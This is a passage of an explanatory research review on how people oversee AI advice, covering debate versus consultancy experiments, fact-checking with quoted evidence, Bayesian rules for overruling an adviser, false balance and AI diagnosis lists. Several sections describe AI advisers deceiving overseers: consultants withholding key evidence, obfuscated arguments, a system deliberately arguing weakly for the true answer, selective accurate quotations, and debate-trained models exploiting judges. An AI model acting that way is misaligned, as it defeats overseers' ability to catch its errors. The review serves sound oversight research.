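Evidence presented without an argument can look neutral even though someone selected it. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, the fact-checker chose what to search for and which sentences to quote. The quotations came from a run that had reached the fact-checker's final verdict, and that run's explanation had to cite all of them. So even when the explanation and verdict were hidden, people saw material that the fact-checker had selected to build its case.

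The researchers limited this problem by training the system to look for information both for and against each claim, and by letting people look through the other search results. But most of the benefit seems to have come from the system's selection of passages, because search results alone barely improved accuracy. The more an overseer needs an AI system to pick out the important passages, the less able she is to notice what it has missed.

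The fact-checker's software accepted only quotations that matched the search results word for word, which rules out invented quotations but not genuine ones that mislead. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence taken out of context could be highly persuasive, especially when the documents are too long or complex for people to check.

People also want to know where evidence comes from. Warren and colleagues withheld the names of the sources and told participants to treat every source as reasonably reliable. Some participants said they found it hard to trust the documents without knowing who had written them. They looked for clues in the wording and format, and sometimes gave more credit to documents that contained statistics. Someone who wanted to mislead them could therefore choose passages with many statistics.

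When an AI system chooses what people look at, it can even leave out the question they need to answer. Xu and colleagues tested a method in which GPT-5-mini divided each problem into smaller ones, asked people for help with those it was unsure about and then put together a final answer. One problem was a conversation in which an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The model divided it into ten gardening tasks, on subjects such as removing weeds and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. The method got all 17 deception cases in this test wrong, while a majority of unaided people had answered nine of them correctly.

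## Does it help when the rival advisers answer each other?

When a language model writes a separate case for each answer, neither case includes a rebuttal of the other. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers, usually over several rounds, so each can rebut the other. In several experiments, people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. But the single adviser was wrong half the time, and an experiment that measured the effect of rebuttals separately found no benefit for human judges.

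### How a debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks that are too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two copies of a system take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal relies on lies being easier to refute than to defend.

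Chess shows why debate between advisers could help a judge who knows less than they do. To prove that a move wins, a single adviser would have to go through every possible reply. In a debate, the opponent names the reply it thinks is best, so the judge has to follow only one line of play. In complexity theory, a judge who can make only quick checks can verify answers that have short proofs (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that almost certainly includes much harder questions. However, real debaters and judges make mistakes.

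Irving and his co-authors first tried the idea with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose the pixels. Experiments with human judges came later.

British and American courts also rely on two sides that each try to win. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) note a common complaint that this system favours the more skilful or better-funded side. Using two copies of the same model removes that advantage but doesn't guarantee that the truth is easier to defend. In earlier debates between people on physics questions, the side with the wrong answer could make an argument so long that neither debater could point to the faulty step, though both knew there was one. A judge may be unable to tell this kind of argument,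 which researchers call an obfuscated argument, from a long, correct one.

Compared with two separate written cases, a debate adds rebuttals and sometimes questions from the judge. It may also discourage advisers from making false claims, because a rival's challenge could lose them the debate. Most experiments, however, compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and the judge can question the adviser.

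### When only the advisers can read the text

Rebuttals didn't help in the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Ten professional writers wrote rebuttals to the existing arguments about the science fiction stories and earned a bonus when judges chose their side. Sixteen judges, selected for their accuracy in a pilot, could look through the story and had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 72.8% of the time after reading the original arguments, 72.2% after also reading the rebuttals, and 74.8% when they saw only quotations. None of these differences was statistically significant.

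Michael and colleagues suspect that these judges could learn enough from the story to pay little attention to the arguments. In their own experiment, only the debaters could read the story, and each of their statements could include up to 250 characters of verified quotations. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate. Most of the 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, came from New York University's debating team.

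Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. Missing evidence was the main problem in the consultancies. About 25 of them ended in a wrong answer, and in half of those the judge never got a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote it. But in almost half of the mistaken debate judgments, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

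The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because the researchers started the debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, and the group of debaters changed over those months. The advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was so bad at defending false answers that judges did better when it argued as a consultant for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%).

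Judges also made confident mistakes. Their scores depended on the probability they gave to the right answer, with a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who declined to take a side, by saying 50% and stopping immediately, would have scored −1. Judges averaged better than that only in debates between people, where they scored −0.89. They averaged −1.24 in consultancies with people and below −1 in both GPT-4 conditions.

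In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument and then picked the most persuasive one. Twenty-one trained judges, who again couldn't read the stories, made 953 judgments about 47 questions. They were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, though on a different set of questions.

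These judges also had a good idea of when they were likely to be right. In debates where they couldn't ask questions, they were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their judgments, and 94% of those were right. An overseer could accept such judgments and send the rest for further checks.

Judges were less accurate when weaker models debated. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it is consistent with the hope that debate will work better as models improve.

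### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Michael and colleagues' judges hadn't read the story they were asked about, so hardly any of them had a view on the question before the debate began. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether debate helps people who already favour one side.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with claims about COVID-19, such as whether men often develop more antibodies than women. They surveyed 650 Americans and chose 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half sceptics who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. In each session, either two copies of GPT-4o debated a claim over three rounds or one copy acted as a consultant. Judges could ask questions in both formats, and each format had 448 sessions.

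Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, slightly worse than debate.

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both among judges with mainstream views and among sceptics. Rahman and colleagues stress that the judges with mainstream views benefited most, which is true only in comparison with consultancy. Consultancy lowered their accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. The resulting gap between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

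More seriously, the researchers didn't assign judges to the two formats at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group with more practice. Comparing their final answers with their initial ones partly corrects for this difference, but careful people may also benefit more from any kind of help.

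The researchers also gave the advisers sources they had collected, with factual sources supporting the true version of each claim and misinformation supporting the false version. Judges couldn't open these sources, but they may have noticed that one side cited more reputable ones. Advisers in normal use would have to find their own sources, although the side with the right answer might well find better ones.

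### Unfamiliar technologies

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and analysed answers from 507 people in five experiments. Each person chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the government banned supersonic passenger flights, and the other was that it supported research on them and then gave up.

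In the main debate experiment, people answered before and after reading a three-round debate. They couldn't question the debaters, but people in the consultancy experiment could question the adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy (p = 1.0).

The 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds because the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final accuracy wasn't clearly better than guessing, with a rough 95% interval from 47% to 68%. The changes of mind are better evidence that debate helped. The counts below follow from the reported percentages.

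| Result | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence before | 57% | 58% |
| Average confidence after | 73% | 68% |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but about as often for the worse as for the better, and it still made people much more confident. After a debate, people who had been wrong were over three times as likely to switch as people who had been right. If the debate had merely made people unsure and they had guessed again, both groups should have switched at about the same rate.

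Two of the other experiments began with the same kind of debate, before participants discussed the question with other people or with AI models. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people switched to the right answer and 25 to a wrong one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. About 10 points is therefore probably a better estimate of the gain than 16.

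Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate about one question and then answer a different question about the same technology. People were right 50.6% of the time on the first question, before the debate, and 58.4% of the time on the second, after it. The test gave p = 1.0 after correction, so the result provides no real support for the claim. The researchers point out that 58.4% is close to the 57.6% in the main debate experiment, but the interval for the difference between the two figures runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. With so few people, the benefit could plausibly carry over fully or not at all.

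The false side may also have been unusually easy to reject. Debaters who defended a false statement had to defend a broader falsehood too. In the supersonic example, one debater had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, while its opponent could cite Concorde.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Debate looks better in these experiments than side-by-side arguments did in earlier ones partly because it faced a weaker competitor. In the experiments where side-by-side arguments failed to improve overall accuracy, people usually compared them with advice that was right more often than not. A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time does a lot of harm, as Rahman and colleagues' results show:

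| What the consultant argued for | Final accuracy of judges who were right at first | Final accuracy of judges who were wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 90% | 75% |
| The wrong answer | 49% | 19% |

Overall, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates held, judges with a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would do better than the debate judges did. The same calculation for Michael and colleagues' human consultants gives a threshold of very roughly 86%.

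Debate's main advantage over consultancy was that fewer people abandoned a right answer. Neither Rahman and colleagues' experiment nor Carro and colleagues' showed that debate was clearly better at correcting people who had started out wrong. But people would abandon right answers much less often if the adviser were rarely wrong. Judges abandoned a right answer in 85 of Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, and the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer in 71 of those.

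Michael and colleagues had good reasons for choosing 50%. It made the judge start from even odds, as in a debate. They also wanted a worst case for training methods based on human approval, which can reward a model for sounding right even when it isn't. This is a sensible test for an overseer who suspects that an AI system is trying to deceive her. It is less informative about ordinary advice, because an ordinary adviser chooses which answer to argue for, and that choice is itself evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) nevertheless applies the term "consultancy" to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

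That evidence can be more useful than a debate. On questions like those in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a language model that could read the stories was right 92.5% of the time. Someone who accepted all its answers would probably have beaten the debate judges, who were right 88% of the time. This works only if the model answers honestly, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can be sure that it does.

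A fairer comparison wouldn't force the consultant to defend false answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) make this change in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, but they study how to reward models during training, not how to advise people.

### Rebuttals, questions or evidence?

Questions from the judge don't seem to explain why debate worked. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy in debates with and without questions, which surprised them because a judge who can ask questions can direct the debate towards whatever she is unsure about. Carro and colleagues' debates also helped people who could only read them.

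Asking more judges worked better than letting one judge ask more questions. When Khan and colleagues combined six people's judgments of the same question and gave more weight to the confident ones, accuracy reached as much as 98%. Carro and colleagues sorted their participants into groups of three afterwards and found that a similar vote would have raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion did not improve accuracy in their experiment with human groups, where it was 63.0% before people talked to one another and 62.2% after.

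Some evidence suggests that rebuttals matter. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the mistaken debate judgments came from judges who stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater arguing for the right answer had failed to respond properly to its opponent in 26% of the mistaken judgments. But these mistakes alone can't show how much rebuttals improve accuracy, because judges may also have got many questions right without a good rebuttal. Parrish and colleagues measured the effect directly and found none, although their judges could read the story.

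The choice of evidence probably matters more than rebuttal. When the text is hidden, everything the judge knows about it comes from the advisers. A dishonest consultant can leave out a passage that weakens their case, and the judge can't tell whether the consultant is hiding something or there is nothing to find. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong answer. An opponent has an incentive to quote the missing passage, and could do so without writing a rebuttal.

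Thirteen of the 16 judges who gave Khan and colleagues feedback said they mostly relied on the quotations. When the researchers removed the arguments and left only the quotations, a language model acting as judge became more accurate. That result may not hold for people, but it is consistent with the slightly higher accuracy that Parrish and colleagues found with quotations alone.

Quotations may also explain why accuracy varied so much between experiments. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story. Carro and colleagues' debaters could not prove what they said, and their judges ended up right less than 60% of the time. But the experiments differed in many other ways, including how much training the judges had.

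### The comparisons nobody has made

None of these experiments tested debate against an adviser that chose its own answer and was usually right. So we don't know whether debate would help people catch a good adviser's occasional mistakes or make them reject too many of its right answers, as side-by-side arguments sometimes did.

The experiments with hidden texts also had no group of human judges who saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Such a group would show whether people need the debate or only the evidence it brings out. The distinction matters because in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, quotations worked better than two complete cases, at least among less practised checkers.

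The AI debaters in these experiments had no special training in debate either. Researchers have begun to train models this way. According to Carro and colleagues, the training has made models less likely to exploit flaws in how they are graded, but it has also taught some debaters to exploit the judge. Such debaters could be harder for a person to judge than any in the experiments so far.

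## When do an AI system's rival cases carry real information?

An overseer whose adviser is usually right may still find that the case against a recommendation looks stronger than the case for it. By simple probability, she should overrule the adviser on that yes-or-no impression alone only if she is right about which case is stronger more often than the adviser is right about the answer. Several common problems make this condition hard to meet.

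### When to overrule the recommendation

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The AI system recommends one of them, and its recommendation is right with probability p. It also writes a case for each answer, and the true answer's case looks stronger to the overseer with probability q. Assume for now that q is the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, 100 questions would divide up like this on average:

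| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True answer's case looks stronger | 48 | 12 |
| False answer's case looks stronger | 32 | 8 |

The stronger-looking case supports the recommendation on 56 questions, and the recommendation is right on 48 of these (86%) and wrong on 8. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that the recommendation is right are 4 to 1 on its own, and the overseer's impression multiplies those odds by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, to give 6 to 1.

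On the other 44 questions, the stronger-looking case opposes the recommendation. The odds are then 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so the recommendation still has a 73% chance of being right. If the overseer overruled it every time, she would correct 12 errors and introduce 32.

She should therefore let a yes-or-no impression overturn the advice only if q is greater than p. When the impression and the recommendation agree, following either leads to the same decision, so whichever is right more often overall must also be right more often when they disagree. This holds even if q differs between right and wrong recommendations, although the odds would change.

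Hiding the recommendation leaves the overseer with only her impression, so she is right 60% of the time instead of 80%. Similarly, in the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, workers who saw both cases without ChatGPT's verdict were less accurate than ChatGPT alone. The results imply that when those workers chose a different answer from ChatGPT's, ChatGPT was right about 63% of the time.

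An overseer's impression of which case is stronger can help her choose which answers to check, even when it is too weak to overturn the advice. If she thoroughly checked the 44 answers where the opposing case looked stronger, she would find 12 of the 20 errors, compared with about nine if she checked 44 answers at random. She might instead reject all 44 if accepting a wrong answer would do more than 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

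### Clear differences and prior knowledge

An overseer usually notices how much stronger one case looks than the other. Suppose one case looks far stronger on 20 questions out of 100, and it supports the true answer 90% of the time. On the other 80 questions, one case looks only slightly stronger, and it supports the true answer 52.5% of the time. The stronger-looking case is still right 60% of the time overall, but the overseer can now do better than accept every recommendation.

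A clear difference has a likelihood ratio of 9, which outweighs the 4 to 1 odds that the recommendation is right. If a clear difference opposes the recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is right falls to 31%. A slight difference has a ratio of only about 1.1, so she should follow the recommendation whichever side the difference favors. If she overrules the recommendation only when a clear difference opposes it, then over 1,000 questions she will correct 36 errors and introduce 16, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 82%. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the odds would be 19 to 1, and even a clear difference wouldn't justify overruling it.

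This strategy requires her to recognise which differences are informative. That may be difficult, since the volunteers studied by Koriat and colleagues were no less confident when they had written down a strong reason against their answer.

The overseer's own opinion adds another likelihood ratio, which is 3 if she would be right 75% of the time without help. If her opinion and the stronger-looking case both oppose the recommendation, the odds that it is right are 4 ÷ (3 × 1.5), or about 0.9 to 1, which is a 47% chance. Her opinion alone would have left the chance at 57%, so even a weak impression of which case is stronger can make the recommendation more likely wrong than right. But this calculation assumes that her opinion didn't affect which case looked stronger to her. It probably did, because people look harder for flaws in arguments they disagree with, and in that case she would be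 counting her opinion twice.

### How well models argue for false answers

The value of q depends on whether the truth is easier to argue for. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found limited evidence that it is. People answered hard questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. The model was more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a wrong answer only when people had been very confident in their own answers before the discussion.

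That fits the idea that people need some knowledge of a subject to tell a good case from a bad one. The questions were hard enough that students in an earlier test got only 47% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, so a case may seem strong for reasons unrelated to its truth.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for right answers in a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to persuade them of either the right answer or the wrong one. People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. At first glance, this suggests a large advantage for the truth.

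But people who took the quiz alone got about 70% right. A persuader with no influence would therefore have seemed to succeed about 70% of the time when arguing for right answers and 30% when arguing for wrong ones. That 40-point gap is close to Claude's 43, so most of Claude's apparent advantage when arguing for the truth probably came from what people already knew. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people's accuracy fell to 55.1%, about 15 points lower than when they took the quiz alone.

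Claude was also more persuasive than paid human persuaders, by 3.5 points when arguing for right answers and 10.3 points when arguing for wrong ones. Part of this difference may arise because the human persuaders already succeeded 85% of the time with right answers, leaving Claude little room to do better. Still, the difference suggests that a fluent model could narrow the gap in persuasiveness between true and false cases.

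Neither experiment measured q directly, because each person heard only one side. If two models produced equally persuasive cases for opposite answers, the effects might cancel out, and an overseer unfamiliar with the subject would then gain little from reading both.

She also needs some idea of how reliable her impressions are. Jones and colleagues found that people could learn which models to trust when they saw the correct answer after each conversation. They followed a model that had always been right 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the first 38% of the time and the second 48%. Overseers of advanced AI systems may often have no feedback, because they most need help with questions whose answers nobody can easily check.

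### When both cases come from the same system

The calculation with p and q assumed that the true answer's case looks just as strong when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. That assumption is doubtful if the same AI system writes the recommendation and both cases. A system that gets a question wrong because it misread a source may repeat the misreading in its case for the true answer, making that case weakest on the questions where the overseer needs it most.

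In the extreme, the case for the recommended answer always looks stronger. An untrustworthy system could cause this deliberately by making a poor case for the true answer, but an honest one might also argue better for the answer it favours. The stronger-looking case would then be right 80% of the time, because it always matches a recommendation that is right 80% of the time. An overseer who treated her impression of the cases as independent evidence would multiply the recommendation's odds of 4 to 1 by another 4, get 16 to 1 and become 94% confident. She should have stayed at 80%, because the cases added no information to the recommendation.

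A high average q therefore doesn't show that an overseer can catch errors. She can catch them only if the case for the true answer looks stronger on some of the questions the system gets wrong. Debate is meant to help by giving a second adviser a reason to argue well for the answer the first one rejects.

A system can also mislead with accurate statements by choosing which ones to include. Suppose there are 12 independent items of evidence, each twice as probable if the answer it favours is true. Nine favour one answer and three favour the other, so together they support the first answer by 2⁶, or 64, to 1. If the system includes three items in the case for each answer to keep the lengths equal, the evidence shown cancels out. The reader would need to know about the six omitted items to see that the answers aren't equally likely.

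People often fail to allow for how evidence was selected, even when they know how it was done. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes an older experiment in which people watched an interview with a cruel prison guard. They generalised from him to other guards even though they knew the researchers had chosen him because he was unusually cruel.

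### Equal space can suggest equal support

Journalists face a similar problem when they quote one expert on each side of a question that most experts consider settled, which critics call false balance. Koehler tested whether false balance misleads people who are also told exactly how many experts take each side.

In three similar experiments, people estimated the overall review scores of ten films. Everyone saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each film had received, and some also read excerpts from its most positive and most negative review. People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between films that critics liked and films that divided them. The effect was largest when people had to rate each excerpt before estimating the score. In that case, people who read excerpts gave the well-liked films an average estimate of 84.0 out of 100, compared with 88.9 among those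 who didn't, while both groups gave the divisive films about the same estimate (53.5 and 53.8).

In another experiment, 393 people each considered one statement about economics. One statement was that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules; 93% of a panel of economists agreed and 2% disagreed. Reading one comment from each side made people think the experts agreed less, even though the percentages were on the same screen. It also made them less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided.

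Most of the earlier research had similar results. News articles that presented both sides of the discredited link between vaccines and autism made readers think experts disagreed more, but two studies of other scientific topics had mixed results. Giving climate contrarians as much space as scientists also makes people perceive less consensus, especially if they support free markets.

A confidence score may therefore not fully correct the impression that two equal cases give an overseer. Even if a system reports 93% confidence, two cases of equal length might make the question look more open than that. But the effects on the film estimates were small, and Koehler asked people how far the experts agreed, not which side was right, so an overseer might lose some confidence and still choose the right answer.

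The loss of confidence may even accompany better judgment. Koehler cites research in which people who saw both sides' arguments in a legal case could make more accurate predictions than people who saw only one side's, and still be less confident in them. Perhaps disagreement makes people feel uncertain whatever the evidence shows, or perhaps seeing two sides leads people to divide the probability more evenly between them.

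### When the right answer isn't on the list

Comparing two cases is enough when one of the answers has to be right, but in medicine and accident investigation the right answer may be one nobody has listed. In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) proposes a system that gives decision-makers several explanations, along with the evidence that would settle which is right. But the theory assumes that the system builds its explanations from a collection that already contains the causes at work.

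A missing possibility can change the answer a lot. Suppose a doctor reads cases for two equally common diseases, where the first produces the patient's symptoms 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If the patient must have one of the two, there is a 90% chance that it's the first. Now suppose that, before considering the symptoms, each disease had only a 35% chance, and a third disease that the system didn't list had a 30% chance. If the third disease also produces the symptoms 90% of the time, the first disease's chance falls to 51%. People can easily miss this because of the unpacking effect.

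*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how often the right diagnosis is missing. The researchers gave 302 difficult published cases to AMIE, a medical language model from Google, and asked for its ten most likely diagnoses. Twenty doctors also wrote lists, with two doctors assigned to each case. Both first worked unaided. Then one could use AMIE, while the other could use only search engines and other standard resources.

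| Who wrote the list | Right diagnosis on the list | Right diagnosis in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors after searching | 44.4% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.7% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE helped doctors think of the right diagnosis. They added it to their lists in 73 cases after using AMIE and in 37 after searching, and dropped it in only 11 and 12 cases, respectively. But they ranked it first about as often after searching as after using AMIE. AMIE seems to have led doctors to consider a wider range of diagnoses, but not to have helped them choose among those diagnoses much more than a search did.

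Doctors using AMIE also did worse than AMIE alone on both measures. McDuff and colleagues suggest that the doctors tended to stick to the lists they had written before seeing the model's suggestions.

An AI system's alternative diagnoses matter most when its first diagnosis is wrong. AMIE's first diagnosis was wrong in 213 cases, and the right one was further down its list in 88 of them, or 41%. In the experiment with radiologists by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong for seven patients, and the right one was further down for three. In more than half of these errors, then, the right diagnosis wasn't on the list, and even a doctor who compared the listed diagnoses perfectly would not have found it there. Both studies used difficult cases and older models, and newer systems may leave out the right diagnosis less often.

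An incomplete list could also do harm, by drawing attention away from a diagnosis the doctor would have thought of herself. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 22 doctors in Japan. Each doctor read 16 patient histories, and half of the doctors also saw an AI system's list of ten diagnoses for each patient. The list included the right diagnosis for eight of the patients. For those eight, doctors who saw the list included the right diagnosis in 84.1% of their answers, compared with 72.7% for doctors who didn't see it. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, the figures were 30.7% and 38.6%.

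This looks like the usual trade-off, and overall accuracy was almost the same with the list (57.4%) as without it (56.3%). But neither of the two differences was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that incomplete lists do harm.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, also showed doctors the model's reasoning. The best of the seven models they tested listed the right disease in 70.3% of cases. Twenty-eight doctors diagnosed five patients each, first alone, then with a list of ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and finally with its reasoning. The less experienced doctors improved once they saw the list, while the specialists, who had done better to begin with, showed no significant gain.

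When the list omitted the right disease, the doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and reading the reasoning didn't fix this. Yu and colleagues warn that such lists can mislead doctors, but their main analysis is weak evidence for that because it counts unchanged answers together with worse ones. A list without the right disease is unlikely to improve a doctor's answer, even if it does no harm.

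### Can models suggest good alternatives?

Newer models can produce sets of hypotheses that compare well with those of experts. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 988 cases from documents such as research papers, accident reports and accounts of computer failures, and removed the conclusions. They asked 15 models to propose hypotheses worth investigating. Another language model compared the proposals in pairs, and its overall ranking closely matched that of human experts.

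Hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked above those taken from the original documents, which ranked above those from the other 12 models. But when the judge scored each set from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs, the hypotheses from the documents came first.

The benchmark also gives only indirect evidence of whether a model leaves out the correct explanation. Hypotheses score well if they are well supported, useful and different from one another, and by design they don't have to appear in the original document. A model could therefore do well without listing the true cause of an accident. A set of plausible explanations that omits the true one may mislead an overseer more than an obviously poor set would.

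A medical study found a clearer weakness. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that models were highly accurate in their final diagnoses but did worse when they had to list the possibilities. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the study tested 21 models on 29 cases, presenting each case in stages. The models may therefore have had less information when they wrote their lists. Still, a high score for final answers doesn't guarantee that a model will supply good alternatives when its answer is wrong.

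Telling a model to reason more systematically doesn't reliably help. Zhong and colleagues let the models choose from 12 structured techniques adapted from intelligence work, including the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The effect ranged from a gain of 88 rating points to a loss of nearly 60, depending on the model. For comparison, about 360 points separated the best model from the worst. Because models could combine several techniques, the results don't show what any one of them contributed.

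Records of the models' work show that some identified several plausible explanations but left many of them out of their final answers, which may be one reason for the losses. An overseer who sees only the final list can't tell that any were left out.

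## How should a display of rival hypotheses be built and tested?

An AI system that finds the right alternatives still has to present them in a form people can use. Designers must decide how to lay out the display, when to show it to the overseer, how many answers to include, and whether the system should argue with her. Researchers have tested some of these choices, but few tests measured whether people caught more of an adviser's mistakes.

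### Rows or columns?

In Heuer's matrix, hypotheses run across the top and evidence runs down the side. Dhami and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, compared this layout with a matrix that had hypotheses down the side and evidence across the top, and with a paragraph of text about each hypothesis. The participants, 161 staff and students at a British university, read 12 items of evidence about two hypotheses and were told how consistent each item was with each hypothesis.

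The researchers built the problem so that people would choose hypothesis A if they counted only supporting evidence, but B if they counted the evidence against each hypothesis, with or without the supporting evidence.

| Layout | Chose A, the answer favoured by supporting evidence alone |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses in columns (the usual ACH matrix) | 34 of 55 (62%) |
| Hypotheses in rows | 20 of 51 (39%) |
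| A paragraph for each hypothesis | 37 of 55 (67%) |

Turning the matrix on its side made people 23 percentage points less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone than the usual matrix did, with a rough 95% interval from 4 to 41. The usual matrix did little better than plain text.

Dhami and colleagues suggest that rows help because people can read everything about one hypothesis before moving on to the next. But people who read the paragraphs did worst, even though the paragraphs also covered one hypothesis at a time. Perhaps a run of "inconsistent" ratings is easier to notice in a row than in prose. If so, that is a problem for the both-sides format, which usually gives a passage of prose for each answer.

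The result comes from a single problem with no true answer, and the researchers hadn't preregistered the study. Layout also made no difference to how people responded when the credibility of the evidence changed. In all three groups, the sum of the two probabilities people gave differed from 100% by an average of 16 to 20 points.

Filling in a matrix row by row seemed to help analysts in the experiment on the four tribes judge which facts were useful, but reading a matrix is a different task. A tool could collect ratings one item at a time and then display them one hypothesis at a time. Nobody seems to have tested that combination.

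Professionals may need less help from the layout. In a second study, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets saw the usual matrix on the first day of a training course. Their choices on two problems suggested that 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% counted only supporting evidence, and 15% counted only evidence against, as ACH recommends. Nearly all of those who weighed both sides changed their choice when the credible evidence pointed the other way, compared with three of the nine who counted only evidence against. The study tested no other layout, so rows might still have helped the 19% who counted only supporting evidence.

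### Before or after the person answers

Many designers ask people for their own answer before showing them advice. This is one of several techniques called cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to aviation and medicine, where one version requires a doctor to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

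The best-known test with AI advice is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

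| What people saw | Found the right ingredient | Found it when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

The forcing functions more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI system's suggestion was wrong, but people with no help still did much better in those cases. Overall accuracy barely changed because, judging by the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the suggestion was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

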